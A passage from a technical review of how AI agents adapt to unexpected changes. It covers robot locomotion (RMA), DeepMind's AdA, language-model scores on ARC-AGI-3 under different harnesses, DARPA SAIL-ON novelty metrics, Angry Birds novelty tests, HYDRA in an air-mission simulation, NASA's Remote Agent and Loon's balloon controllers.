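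### A walking robot that adapts in under a second

Rapid Motor Adaptation, or RMA, separates adaptation from robustness more precisely. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation in two phases:

1. A base policy learns to walk by PPO. Besides the joint readings and its last action, it receives eight numbers that summarise the current conditions. A second network produces this summary from 17 true values in the simulator: the payload and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. The two networks learn together, so the summary comes to contain whatever helps the robot walk.
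2. The real robot can't measure those 17 values. An adaptation module therefore learns to estimate the eight-number summary from the last half second of joint readings and commands. This is possible because the distance a leg moves in response to a command depends on the load and the ground.

On the robot, the policy acts 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate 10 times a second. All the weights stay fixed.

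The payload ranged from 0 to 6 kilograms in training and 0 to 7 in the simulated tests. Friction ranged from 0.05 to 4.5 in training and 0.04 to 6.0 in the tests. The conditions changed without notice, about once a second on average.

| Method | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Base policy with the true summary | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Robust policy with no information about conditions | 62.4% |
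| Policy that estimates the 17 physical values themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| Summary tuned on trial runs in the test environment | 41.7% |

Adaptation adds about 11 percentage points over the robust policy, which is the right comparison, so robustness alone was enough for most of the successes. Switching off the module makes the difference look larger because that policy had learned to rely on a summary it no longer received.

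The policy that estimated the physical values did worse than the one that estimated nothing. Kumar and colleagues conclude that identifying those values is difficult and unnecessary. HYDRA similarly had trouble telling a heavier cart from a weaker push. RMA avoids this problem because conditions that call for the same action can share the same summary. In open-world learning terms, RMA improves accommodation by giving up most of characterisation.

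The real robot also coped with some conditions beyond its training. It carried loads of up to 12 kilograms, equal to its own weight and twice the heaviest load in training, with a high success rate. With the module switched off and more than 8 kilograms on its back, it rarely fell but didn't move forward. With the module on, it got down the stairs of a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials, though it had never trained on stairs. It also crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-covered feet in 90 per cent of trials.

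These successes may not have taken the robot far outside what it experienced in training. The friction on the oil could well have been within the training range. The robot also has no camera, so a stair may feel much like the uneven ground it trained on. Kumar and colleagues themselves write that training should cover whatever the robot will meet.

RMA adapts in less than a second. According to the RMA paper, an earlier method that adjusted a similar summary from trial runs needed four to eight minutes of walking data. HYDRA needed at least six attempts to recover on the heavy cart, while RMA adapts within a single attempt. RMA's base policy was trained with model-free reinforcement learning, so such training does not in itself prevent quick adaptation. The DQN in the CartPole++ comparison had trained on only one cart.

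### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes a DeepMind agent that has to discover rules, whereas the robots had to infer physical quantities. In its simulated three-dimensional world, certain objects react when they meet. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. The agent receives its goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden.

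The agent, called AdA, trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion combinations of landscape, goal and rules. It had between one and six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each attempt, but the agent kept its memory, so it could earn more reward by using an early attempt to find out which objects combine.

The clearest example is a task where combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end. AdA tries different pairs in its first attempts and uses the right pair more efficiently in later ones. By its eighth attempt, it does nearly as well as a version trained further on the test tasks.

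Extra attempts improved AdA's score on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks. Its score on the first attempt matched that of an agent trained only for single attempts, so the later gains are evidence of adaptation and not just of a more robust starting policy. On 30 handwritten tasks, AdA improved with practice about as quickly as human players. Some players reported lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores.

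AdA is weaker evidence than RMA for model-free learning in particular. Bauer and colleagues call its training algorithm model-based, because it learns to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices up to four steps ahead. However, it does not predict future states of the world, so it has no explicit model like HYDRA's.

The 1,000 test tasks were new to AdA but came from the same distribution as its training tasks. One of the handwritten tasks was less like the training tasks because the player had to use one object as a tool to move another, which almost never happens in training. People solved this task, but AdA did not.

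AdA's ability to keep learning also depended on its training. A version trained with at most six attempts per task stopped improving after 13 attempts. When Bauer and colleagues raised the limit to 24 and lengthened the agent's memory to match, it kept improving for more than half an hour. A designer therefore has to foresee how long the agent will need to learn as well as what it will face.

### Language models in games without instructions

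A language-model agent receives its context, a text containing its instructions and a record of events so far, and writes its next action. Each result goes into the context and can influence later actions, while the weights stay fixed. This resembles AdA's memory, except that the language model is trained mainly on text from many sources instead of a designer's catalogue of tasks.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents 135 small games that test how such agents handle unfamiliar situations. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player must work out the controls, rules and goal without instructions. The first level is easy, and later levels combine rules the player has discovered. The foundation has made only 25 of the games public. It uses another 55 to test commercial models and reserves the rest for a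 competition.

The human baseline *h* for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. An agent that takes *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², with a limit on the extra credit for beating the baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. The scoring rewards learning from little experience, but it does not account for how much an agent computes between actions.

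The baseline comes from tests on about 500 members of the public. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game if at least two of them finished it. So when the foundation says that people can solve all the games, it doesn't mean that every person can.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its successor reached 30.16 per cent in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for the model, which OpenAI released in September, one from each of two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each frame to the model and the model's action back to the game.

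The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between actions, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the older part of a long conversation.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter |
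|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns come from the same model, so the gap comes from what the harness preserves between actions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Memory appears to matter more here than the amount of reasoning before each move.

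An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same two changes to memory for that model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a new score of 38.3 per cent. The model scored 7.8 per cent in the official harness. That increase is larger than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two scores may cover different sets of games.

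The 62.7 per cent score is fairer for comparing companies. Both of Astra's scores were still circulating in late October, when EconoTimes (2026) noted in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* that OpenAI's announcement had highlighted the higher one.

In the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, but it needed a great deal of computing. The best run in the Standard harness cost about $26,000, or about $475 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses.

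### Models written during play

Astra's results show that an agent with fixed weights can learn new rules quickly, but not that an agent can do without a model. Astra's notes listed objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. One note gives the player's coordinates on turn 5 and records that the player is carrying nothing and facing west.

In another harness, Astra could run code and wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and wrote one that compared its predictions with what it observed. That last program does much the same job as HYDRA's plan inconsistency monitor. The language model adapted partly by building and checking an explicit model, without an engineer writing the equations first. The agents in *Schema* (2026) rely entirely on this method, learning unknown environments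 by writing programs that describe them.

Researchers disagree about why earlier models scored badly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) attributes the low scores to perception rather than planning. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not the limit, because a harness with handwritten strategies raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game through the same interface. On another game, the model still scored 0 with that harness.

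*DiG-bench* (2026) helps separate the possible causes. Models play its text games both with and without being given the rules, and the difference in performance shows how much of the difficulty lies in discovering them. The project also produced text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games. People needed fewer steps than models in the original games but not in the text versions, which suggests that some of their advantage came from seeing the grid.

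### A new game is not a changed game

ARC-AGI-3 tests only part of what an open-world agent must do. Everything in a new game is unfamiliar, so the agent has no change to detect and no old behavior to unlearn, and it knows from the start that it should explore. Later levels add rules but generally leave the earlier ones valid. The games are also deterministic, so one failed prediction proves a rule wrong. HYDRA, by contrast, had to decide whether a shortage of logs was bad luck or a lasting change.

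After an agent has played a game for hours, its context is full of evidence for the original rules. If a key then stops working without warning, that evidence could slow the agent's adaptation, much as a buffer of successful crossings slowed the learner at the bridge. The robot hand's failures after its physics changed suggest the same effect, but a language model may handle old evidence quite differently from the hand's small recurrent network.

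An experimenter could test this with the existing games by letting an agent finish several levels, changing one rule without notice, and counting the actions until the agent recovers. A second agent, the control, would play with the changed rule from the start. If the first agent took longer, the difference would be the delay caused by its outdated knowledge. Some of the altered games should include chance, to measure how often the agent reports a change when none has occurred.

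### What the designer must foresee

The main objection to all these results is that the agents adapt only to variations their training prepared them for. An environment that p never produces contributes nothing to the average reward, so training doesn't shape what the policy does there. The policy may still act sensibly, as RMA did with a 12-kilogram load, or it may fail, as AdA did when it needed a tool.

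The objection is correct, but HYDRA's list of adjustable numbers has the same limit. To cover something new, such as wind, HYDRA's designer would write a new process by hand, while RMA's designer would add wind to the simulator and train again. RMA's original training took about 27 hours on a desktop computer. OpenAI trained its Rubik's cube policy for months.

The objection applies less to language models, because nobody at OpenAI wrote a list of the private games. But outsiders can't check which games or puzzles a company used in training. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour code of the earlier ARC puzzles in its reasoning, though the prompt didn't mention it. The ARC Prize Foundation takes this as a sign that those puzzles were well represented in the model's training.

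Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's rise to 30 per cent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers training aimed at such tasks a plausible explanation. It also reports that Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a private set of puzzles when the rules appeared in less familiar combinations. Broad training helps users, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that the model adapted to something new.

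Even when such an agent adapts correctly, an engineer may be unable to tell what it inferred. When RMA's robot stepped onto the oil, two of the eight numbers in its summary changed visibly, but no label connects either to friction.

Akkaya and colleagues trained small networks to predict physical properties of the cube from the memory of the robot hand's policy. The networks were right about whether the cube was larger or smaller than average in over 80 per cent of cases, but for its mass they were right only 50 to 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. The method works only for quantities an engineer already thinks to test, and it requires a simulator that supplies their true values.

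Astra's notes are far easier to read, and an engineer could check a rule in them against the game. In the Standard harness, those notes are all that Astra carries from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, and at maximum effort Astra scored 36 points higher with the adapter than in the Standard harness.

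## Evaluations by independent teams, and comparisons with people

An agent's designers can make it look more adaptable than it is by choosing the changes they test it on. For example, if they plan to make the cart heavier, they will probably include the cart's mass among the numbers the agent can adjust. This need not be dishonest, since anyone who expects a particular change while writing the software will tend to prepare for it. In its call for proposals for SAIL-ON, DARPA criticised existing research because the same people developed the solution and invented the novelty. HYDRA's designers only partly avoided this problem, since they used other groups' novelties but chose which ones.

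### A firewall between designers and testers

SAIL-ON ran from 2019 to 2023, with ten teams that designed agents and six that evaluated them. Holder and colleagues describe a firewall between the two groups, meant to keep the test novelties unknown to the agents and their designers. The evaluation teams wrote novelty generators, programs that alter a task, for Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and VizDoom. They also covered image recognition and activity recognition, where the agent only labels what it sees. DARPA preferred generators with unpredictable output to a fixed set of prepared changes because designers might guess the prepared ones.

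The programme held three major evaluations, each with more types of novelty and more domains than the last. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and a separate military one. Testing in several domains guards against another kind of tailoring, because an agent that copes with any change to Monopoly may be relying on its designers' knowledge of the game.

The firewall did not separate the teams completely. DARPA planned for both groups to revise the novelty hierarchy together and to agree on the software that connected agents to tests. It also encouraged the agent teams to share their own practice generators. After the first evaluation, the agent teams presumably had some idea of the changes each evaluation team tended to make.

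### One trial and its scores

In a trial using Monopoly, for example, the agent and a baseline both learn from ordinary games beforehand. The baseline is a state-of-the-art agent with no special means of handling novelty. Both then play a series of games. At some point the generator changes a rule, such as the price of a property, and the change lasts for the rest of the series. The agent has to report the novelty as soon as it can while continuing to play. In the final phase of SAIL-ON, it also had to describe the novelty in a vocabulary based on the hierarchy. The evaluators repeat the trial many times and vary when the change occurs.

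Holder and colleagues list three measures of detection:

- CDT is the share of correctly detected trials, those in which the agent reports a novelty after the change and never before it.
- FP is the share of trials with at least one false alarm before the change.
- FN-CDT is the average number of games between the change and the report, in correctly detected trials only.

If an agent raises a false alarm in two trials out of ten, misses the change in one and reports it correctly in seven, its CDT is 0.7 and its FP is 0.2. The delay is an average over only the seven successes, so an agent that notices only the most obvious changes can have a very short delay.

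Two formulas measure how well the agent copes, where P is a measure of performance such as the share of games won:

NRP = P_agent, after / P_baseline, before

PTI = P_agent, after / (P_agent, after + P_baseline, after)

NRP stands for novelty reaction performance and PTI for performance task improvement. Suppose the agent scores 0.9 after the change, while the baseline scores 1.0 before it and 0.3 after. The agent's NRP is 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.9, so it performs nearly as well in the changed world as the baseline did in the original one. Its PTI is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. A PTI of 0.5 would mean the agent and the baseline did equally well after the change.

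Neither result proves that the agent adapted, because an agent whose strategy never depended on the altered rule could get the same scores. The evaluators therefore also calculate both measures over the first tenth of the games after the change, and PTI over the last tenth. Suppose an adaptive agent scores 0.3 in the first tenth and about 0.97 afterwards, while the baseline stays at 0.3. The agent's overall average is still 0.9, but its initial NRP is 0.3 and its initial PTI is 0.5. An agent that the change never affected would have an initial NRP of 0.9.

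NRP can also hide a loss, because it compares the agent's performance after the change with a baseline agent's performance before it. If the baseline won 50 per cent of its games before the change, an agent that falls from winning 80 per cent to 50 per cent gets a perfect NRP of 1. Readers also need the agent's own score before the change to interpret its NRP.

### What the organisers concluded

Holder and colleagues draw several lessons from SAIL-ON but give no scores to support them. The group includes the programme's manager and one of Coltrane's designers, so the lessons are best read as the judgement of well-informed insiders.

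Recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection. Some agents withstood a novelty because their approach did not rely on the details that had changed, so they did not need to notice the change. Looking for novelties also uses resources that the agent could devote to the task.

Another lesson complicates the case for diagnosis. The agent teams developed ways to characterise novelties, but this did not significantly help their agents adapt. However, repairing a model also characterises the novelty. When HYDRA raises the cart's mass in its model from 1 to 10, the new value both describes what changed and corrects the model. This kind of characterisation can help, since on the heavy cart only the version of HYDRA with repair recovered.

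The most likely explanation is that "characterisation" covers both reporting the type of novelty, which SAIL-ON required of its agents, and updating an agent's internal model. A label such as "environment" does not give a planner the new strength of gravity. An agent could report the wrong label, or report the right one after it had already recovered, without any effect on its play. Holder and colleagues do not say whether their lesson concerns only the reports or also the model updates, so this explanation is a guess.

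On either reading, the lesson weakens the idea that an agent must find the true cause to recover. HYDRA's repairs on the two-dimensional cart, which were useful but false, also weaken it. The lesson does not refute the narrower claim that an agent that plans with a model recovers faster once the model's predictions are right again. An experimenter could separate the two claims by replacing some of an agent's correct repairs with false ones that fit the last episode equally well. If the agent recovered just as fast, finding the true cause would not matter for that task, though it would still matter to an engineer who read the repair.

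These lessons may not carry over to systems that only classify what they see. Holder and colleagues point out that an agent in an interactive domain can look for evidence by acting, whereas a classifier shown a new species needs someone to supply its name.

### Angry Birds with gravity upside down

*NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested people and agents on the same novelties in Angry Birds. It applied one novelty of each of the eight types to five kinds of problem: hitting a target with a single force or with several, and rolling, dropping or sliding an object onto it. In all 40 combinations, the solution to the ordinary level no longer works, and the player has to deal with the novelty to pass. This makes the levels a better test of adaptation than of detection, because a player can detect the novelty just by noticing that the usual shot fails.

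Each of the 11 agents played 40 trials of every combination. A trial had 1 to 40 ordinary levels and then 40 altered ones. The 47 human volunteers, none experienced at the game, each played ten trials, with one to four ordinary levels and only four altered ones per trial.

The table shows the percentage of altered levels passed in the second half of the series, which is the last 20 levels for agents and the last two for people. Eagle's Wing chooses among five strategies that its designers wrote by hand. NAPPING is a component that helps an existing agent adapt.

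| Novelty | People | DQN, frozen | DQN, still learning | DQN with NAPPING | Eagle's Wing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs or blocks have a new colour | 95 | 65 | 66 | 79 | 40 |
| A fan blows objects to the right | 85 | 6 | 21 | 73 | 5 |
| A known updraught gets stronger | 78 | 7 | 13 | 56 | 8 |
| Round wooden objects become magnetic | 69 | 10 | 24 | 75 | 30 |
| The slingshot moves to the other side | 97 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
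| Gravity points upwards | 92 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The updraught becomes a downdraught | 78 | 7 | 9 | 45 | 9 |
| A storm starts after the first bird | 76 | 27 | 21 | 21 | 12 |
| Average | 84 | 15 | 19 | 44 | 13 |

The two DQN columns without NAPPING support the claim that ordinary model-free learning adapts slowly. All the learning agents were told when the novelty began, so they didn't have to detect it. Even so, after at least 20 altered levels, the DQN that kept learning averaged only four percentage points more than the frozen version. A second model-free learner, whose network has a module for relations between objects, improved from 13 to 16 per cent.

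With NAPPING, those two learners reached 44 and 45 per cent. A suitable addition to a model-free agent can therefore greatly speed up adaptation, but four of the seven people who created NovPhy also developed NAPPING, so the test was not independent. HYDRA was not among the 11 agents, so the results don't show whether repairing a model would have worked better.

An even simpler addition also helped Pig Shooter, an agent that fires only at pigs and passed about 1 per cent of the altered levels. Gamage and colleagues extended it into Naive Adapt, which responds to a novelty by trying combinations of target, trajectory and delay. When one works, the agent repeats it until it fails. Naive Adapt doesn't diagnose what has changed, but it averaged 18 per cent, about the same as the DQN that kept learning. Like HYDRA's re-prioritisation of tasks, it searches through a small set of complete actions.

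The zeros in the table have little to do with learning. Gamage and colleagues gave the agents a trajectory planner, which calculates how to launch a bird so that it reaches a chosen target under ordinary conditions. The planner is a small explicit model that assumes a fixed world, so its answers became useless when the slingshot moved or gravity reversed, and the learning agents could not change it. With gravity reversed, an agent that launched birds at random passed 3 per cent of levels, more than any other agent. An agent able to adjust the planner's value for gravity might have done much better.

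### How far ahead people were

People also detected changes far more reliably, correctly identifying 96 per cent of novelties, usually in the first altered level. Datalab, the best of the four agents that had to detect changes for themselves, managed about 45 per cent and took roughly eight levels. Gamage and colleagues used whichever detector settings gave each of these agents the best detection results, so the figures probably overstate how well the agents detect changes. However, the comparison also favours people, because they can see a pink pig or a slingshot on the wrong side at a glance, while the detectors tracked only changes in the share of levels passed.

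Pig Shooter's results also show that a short delay can be misleading. With gravity reversed, it needed an average of 2.5 levels to report the change, but it did so correctly in only 1 per cent of trials.

The human results partly support the organisers' view of detection. When the updraught got stronger in levels that required a single force, people adapted equally well whether or not they noticed it. In some other combinations, people who took longer to notice the change tended to pass fewer levels.

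No agent had a higher pass rate than people except with the magnetic objects, even though the agents had ten times as many altered levels to learn from. Over the first four altered levels, no agent matched people. But people started with other advantages, because they had lifelong experience of wind, magnets and falling objects, while the DQN had trained only on ordinary levels of the same kind.

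Some of the gap is unrelated to novelty. *Hi-Phy* (2021), which presents physical reasoning tasks in the same game, reports that no agent had beaten people in the contests held after each year's Angry Birds AI competition since 2013. A fair estimate of novelty's effect on performance would compare how far each player's pass rate fell, which can't be calculated from the averages after the change alone.

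These results are also old for such a fast-moving field. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't show whether the gap has closed, because those games don't test how an agent copes when rules it already knows change.

### A military simulation

*Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues) tested HYDRA on a simulated air mission in which aircraft have to destroy an enemy target without being hit by surface-to-air missiles. A novelty appears at a random point in a series of 20 battles, and HYDRA compares the outcome of each battle with its model's prediction.

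The table gives percentages from the more detailed of two simulators. The baseline is a planner that never repairs its model.

| Change | Target destroyed, baseline | Target destroyed, HYDRA | Aircraft surviving, baseline | Aircraft surviving, HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles reach further | 0 | 9 | 0 | 64 |
| The target withstands more damage | 0 | 64 | 100 | 93 |
| Severe weather affects part of the area | 0 | 71 | 100 | 100 |

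In a fourth test, something the aircraft must not hit appeared near the target, and the right response was to call off the attack. The baseline hit it in every battle, and HYDRA hit it in 5 per cent of battles. HYDRA learned of the mistake from a simulated news report after the battle, so it did not have to detect this novelty on its own.

Repair clearly helped, but the benefit was only partial in the first row, where HYDRA saved most of its aircraft from the longer-range missiles but rarely completed the mission. This fits the designers' decision to give the loss of an aircraft extra weight in the inconsistency score. The first row also illustrates a weakness in PTI. The baseline destroyed no targets after any of the three changes, so HYDRA's PTI is 1 in every row, whether it succeeded 9 or 71 per cent of the time. Its NRP values of 0.09, 0.64 and 0.71 match its success rates, because the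 baseline had destroyed every target before the changes.

Chao and colleagues also report false alarms, which HYDRA's other tests left out. In the trials with longer-range missiles, HYDRA wrongly reported a novelty 22 per cent of the time and destroyed the target in only 78 per cent of battles before the change. In the trials with the tougher target, the figures were 17 and 83 per cent. The two figures add up to 100 in both sets of trials, so HYDRA probably mistook failures in the unchanged but unpredictable simulation for signs of a change. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that their model did not yet cover all of this randomness. There were no false alarms in the simpler simulator, which is less random.

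HYDRA's clearest recovery from a false diagnosis came in the simpler simulator. In one test, enemy aircraft patrolled a different area, and in another, a new, more advanced enemy aircraft appeared. HYDRA explained the losses in both tests by raising the range of the enemy's missiles in its model by one grid cell, the same repair it made when the range really had increased. It then planned a route further from the missile site, which happened to avoid the aircraft too. It destroyed the target in every later battle, but only half its own aircraft survived.

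According to Chao and colleagues' figures, the false repair removed all of the inconsistency in the next battle, which left nothing in that battle to prompt HYDRA to search for another cause. A commander who accepted the repair as correct would conclude that the enemy had better missiles. If the enemy aircraft then moved to the new route, the commander would get no warning from HYDRA's model.

The study extends HYDRA to a noisier setting, but it was not an independent evaluation. Three of its seven authors designed HYDRA, and the other four had helped define what counts as novelty in military simulations. The designers chose by hand what a repair could change: areas of severe weather, no-fly zones, protected objects near a target, and the missile range and durability of enemy units. That list includes the correct answer to all four tests in the detailed simulator. The baseline was another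 planner, so the study provides no evidence of how a model-free agent would have performed.

### Secret tests and unmeasured difficulty

Holder and colleagues concede that keeping test novelties secret makes it hard for peer reviewers to verify the scores, though they consider the separation essential. If the evaluators publish a novelty after the test, reviewers can repeat the experiment, but later designers can prepare their agents for that novelty. Gamage and colleagues supply 350 levels for each of their templates and a program to generate more, which makes their results easier to reproduce but also lets anyone train an agent on the test novelties, such as upside-down gravity.

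Neither secret nor public tests have an agreed measure of difficulty. DARPA asked the evaluation teams for sets of progressively harder changes, but without such a measure, an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time may adapt well or may have faced easy changes. A team also can't show that this year's test is as hard as last year's.

The NovPhy results show that difficulty depends heavily on the agent. People found the moved slingshot the easiest novelty, with a pass rate of 97 per cent, but every agent scored zero on it. The magnetic objects were the hardest novelty for people and the second easiest for the DQN with NAPPING. Evaluators could measure difficulty by how far a baseline's performance falls, but the result would then depend on which baseline they chose. For example, the moved slingshot would seem maximally difficult if the baseline relied on the trajectory planner.

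The same type of change can also be harder to handle in one environment than in another. When the enemy's missiles had a longer range, HYDRA destroyed the target in every later battle in the simpler simulator, but in 9 per cent of them in the detailed one. In the detailed simulator, chance could decide whether an aircraft escaped the missiles, so the outcome of a single battle was a less reliable guide to what had changed.

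## Evidence from systems in operation

In nearly all the tests described so far, an experimenter chose the change. Systems in operation also meet changes that nobody planned, and their failures have real consequences. This evidence is harder to interpret because there is rarely an otherwise identical system for comparison, the operator often decides what to publish, and many systems mix learned behaviour, hand-written rules and human help. However, the records of a spacecraft, some stratospheric balloons and a fleet of driverless taxis are detailed enough to separate much of what the agent did from what people did.

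### A diagnostic program in space

In May 1999, NASA let a program named Remote Agent control parts of Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues describe the program's three main components in *Remote Agent Experiment*. A planner turned goals, such as photographing asteroids, into a schedule of tasks. An executive carried out the schedule by sending commands. The third component, Livingstone, diagnosed faults from a model of the spacecraft, using the same kind of consistency test as the 1987 circuit engine.

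Livingstone's model listed the possible modes of each piece of hardware. A switch's modes included on, off, stuck on, stuck off and unknown. After each command, Livingstone looked for a combination of modes that agreed with the sensor readings. If the executive turned a switch off but the switch's sensor still reported that it was on, either the switch or the sensor could be stuck. The model included both possibilities, so another reading, such as the electric current, could show which one was stuck.

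The experiment included four simulated faults, which JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) describes. Two real faults also occurred.

| Fault | Simulated or real | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The camera won't switch off | Simulated | Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the camera's power use |
| An electronics unit stops working | Simulated | Remote Agent reset it |
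| A sensor fails | Simulated | Remote Agent identified the sensor, not the device it measured, as the problem |
| A thruster is stuck off | Simulated | Remote Agent switched to other thrusters |
| Remote Agent fails to turn off the ion engine | Real | Engineers stopped the experiment and found a software bug |
| A message about the ion engine gets lost | Real | Remote Agent continued with a wrong estimate of the engine's state |

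The thruster fault is another case in which an agent could recover without a complete diagnosis. Livingstone could infer from an error in the spacecraft's orientation that one of two valves was stuck closed, but not which one. Switching to another control mode would work whichever valve was stuck.

Remote Agent's model already listed all four simulated faults, so none of them was a novelty. Engineers produced the faults by feeding in false readings that matched the listed failures. Livingstone chose among known modes and left the model unchanged. The flight therefore showed that a spacecraft could diagnose and work around anticipated faults without help from the ground. For anything else, Livingstone had only the "unknown" mode, which could flag a surprise but gave the planner little information to plan with.

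### Two faults that nobody staged

The ion engine should have shut down on the second morning, but Remote Agent never sent the command. Two parts of the executive were running at the same time, without a safeguard to keep them from interfering with each other, and each ended up waiting indefinitely for the other. According to JPL, the bug had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground.

Livingstone's model covered switches, valves, sensors and other hardware, but not the executive's own code, so it had no mode that described this fault. In its announcement, JPL nevertheless credited Remote Agent with providing the clues that solved the problem. Bernard and colleagues report in a fuller account that engineers sent low-level commands to get more information, stopped the experiment, and identified the bug by late afternoon. The agent's records may well have helped the engineers make the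 diagnosis.

Overnight, the engineers designed and tested a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining 30 per cent of their objectives. They also wrote a fix for the bug. The mission's managers accepted the new experiment but rejected the fix because they thought it had not been tested enough. A review board had already become wary of late software changes. It rejected 18 of 66 requests in all, including six of the last ten.

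That caution would also be an obstacle for an agent that repairs its own model. HYDRA can change its model in seconds, and nobody tests the new model before HYDRA uses it. Managers who turned down an overnight fix from their own engineers would probably hesitate to accept one from the agent. But they might be more willing to accept a changed number than changed code, since they readily approved new goals for the second experiment.

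During that second experiment, a message about the ion engine never reached Remote Agent. The program didn't receive regular updates of every value, so its estimate of the engine's state became wrong and stayed wrong. The error happened to be harmless, and the experiment met its remaining objectives. Bernard and colleagues never found out why the message was lost, but they had known that the program was vulnerable to such losses. An explicit model can therefore become out of date when observations don't reach it.

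NASA later tested a more powerful version of Livingstone on the Earth Observing-1 satellite. *Artificial Intelligence May Aid Space Mission Technical Glitches* reports encouraging results, but the faults in this test were also simulated.

### Balloons trained in simulated winds

Loon, a sister company of Google, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access. The balloons had no propellers, so to stay near a place on the ground, they had to rise or sink to a height where the wind blew in a useful direction. Loon and Google AI trained a neural network to control the balloons' altitude, and Bellemare and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in 2020.

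The controller was closely related to the DQN that performed poorly with the heavy cart. Candido (2020) explains in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the controller learned through a form of Q-learning that estimates a distribution of possible outcomes for each action instead of only their average. It trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. In flight, the network only calculated its next action, and a separate safety layer guarded against dangerous ones.

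The learned controller was first tested in flight above Peru in July 2019, while a second balloon flew nearby under StationSeeker, the controller that Loon's engineers had refined over many years. Neither balloon needed human intervention, and the one under the learned controller stayed closer to its target throughout. A later version steered several balloons over the Pacific for 39 days, totalling nearly 3,000 flight hours. It stayed within 50 kilometres of its target more often than StationSeeker and used less power. Loon then moved the learned controller into normal operation.

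This is unusually good evidence for a field case because it includes a comparison with another controller. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer, so he had an interest in the project's success, but he had also helped build the controller that performed worse. Loon closed in 2021, which limited how long the learned controller could be tested in service.

Varied training winds made the transfer from simulation possible. Osprey explains in *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI* that the developers filled gaps in historical records and forecasts with random noise to represent other plausible winds. This is domain randomisation applied to the wind. The same forecast could come with many different real winds, so training favoured policies that didn't rely entirely on the forecast.

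*The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) describes a public simulator that Google based on this work. The simulator uses a neural network trained on historical weather to generate realistic forecasts, then adds noise to produce the winds the balloon will meet. The controller receives a wind estimate for each altitude and a measure of its uncertainty.

Those estimates also change during the flight. A statistical method called a Gaussian process compares the forecast with the winds the balloon has measured along its route, then estimates the forecast's error at other heights. The learned policy stays fixed, but its input improves as the balloon takes more measurements. Rapid Motor Adaptation also combines a fixed policy with an estimate that changes during operation. The balloon's policy is model-free, but the system includes an explicit estimate of the wind, which probably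 accounts for some of its success.

The developers had also prepared for most of the variation in the real winds, so the flights are better evidence of broad training than of recovery from a novelty. Osprey, an atmospheric scientist, warned that the controller might do less well elsewhere. Near the equator, winds at different heights can blow in usefully different directions for months at a time, and disturbances from higher latitudes probably also made station-keeping easier during the test.

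### A planner for the same balloons

Five years later, a model-based planner outperformed Loon's released controller in the public simulator. *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control* (Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the planner, which uses equations for the balloon's motion and the same corrected wind estimates that the learned controller receives. It looks 12 hours ahead, adjusts its planned actions to keep the predicted path near the target, and replans every 72 minutes.

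| Average over 10,000 simulated flights | Planner | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km of the target | 39.4% | 31.8% |
| Computing time per step | 0.131 seconds | 0.0011 seconds |
| Violations of the battery safety limit | 8.7 | 22.1 |

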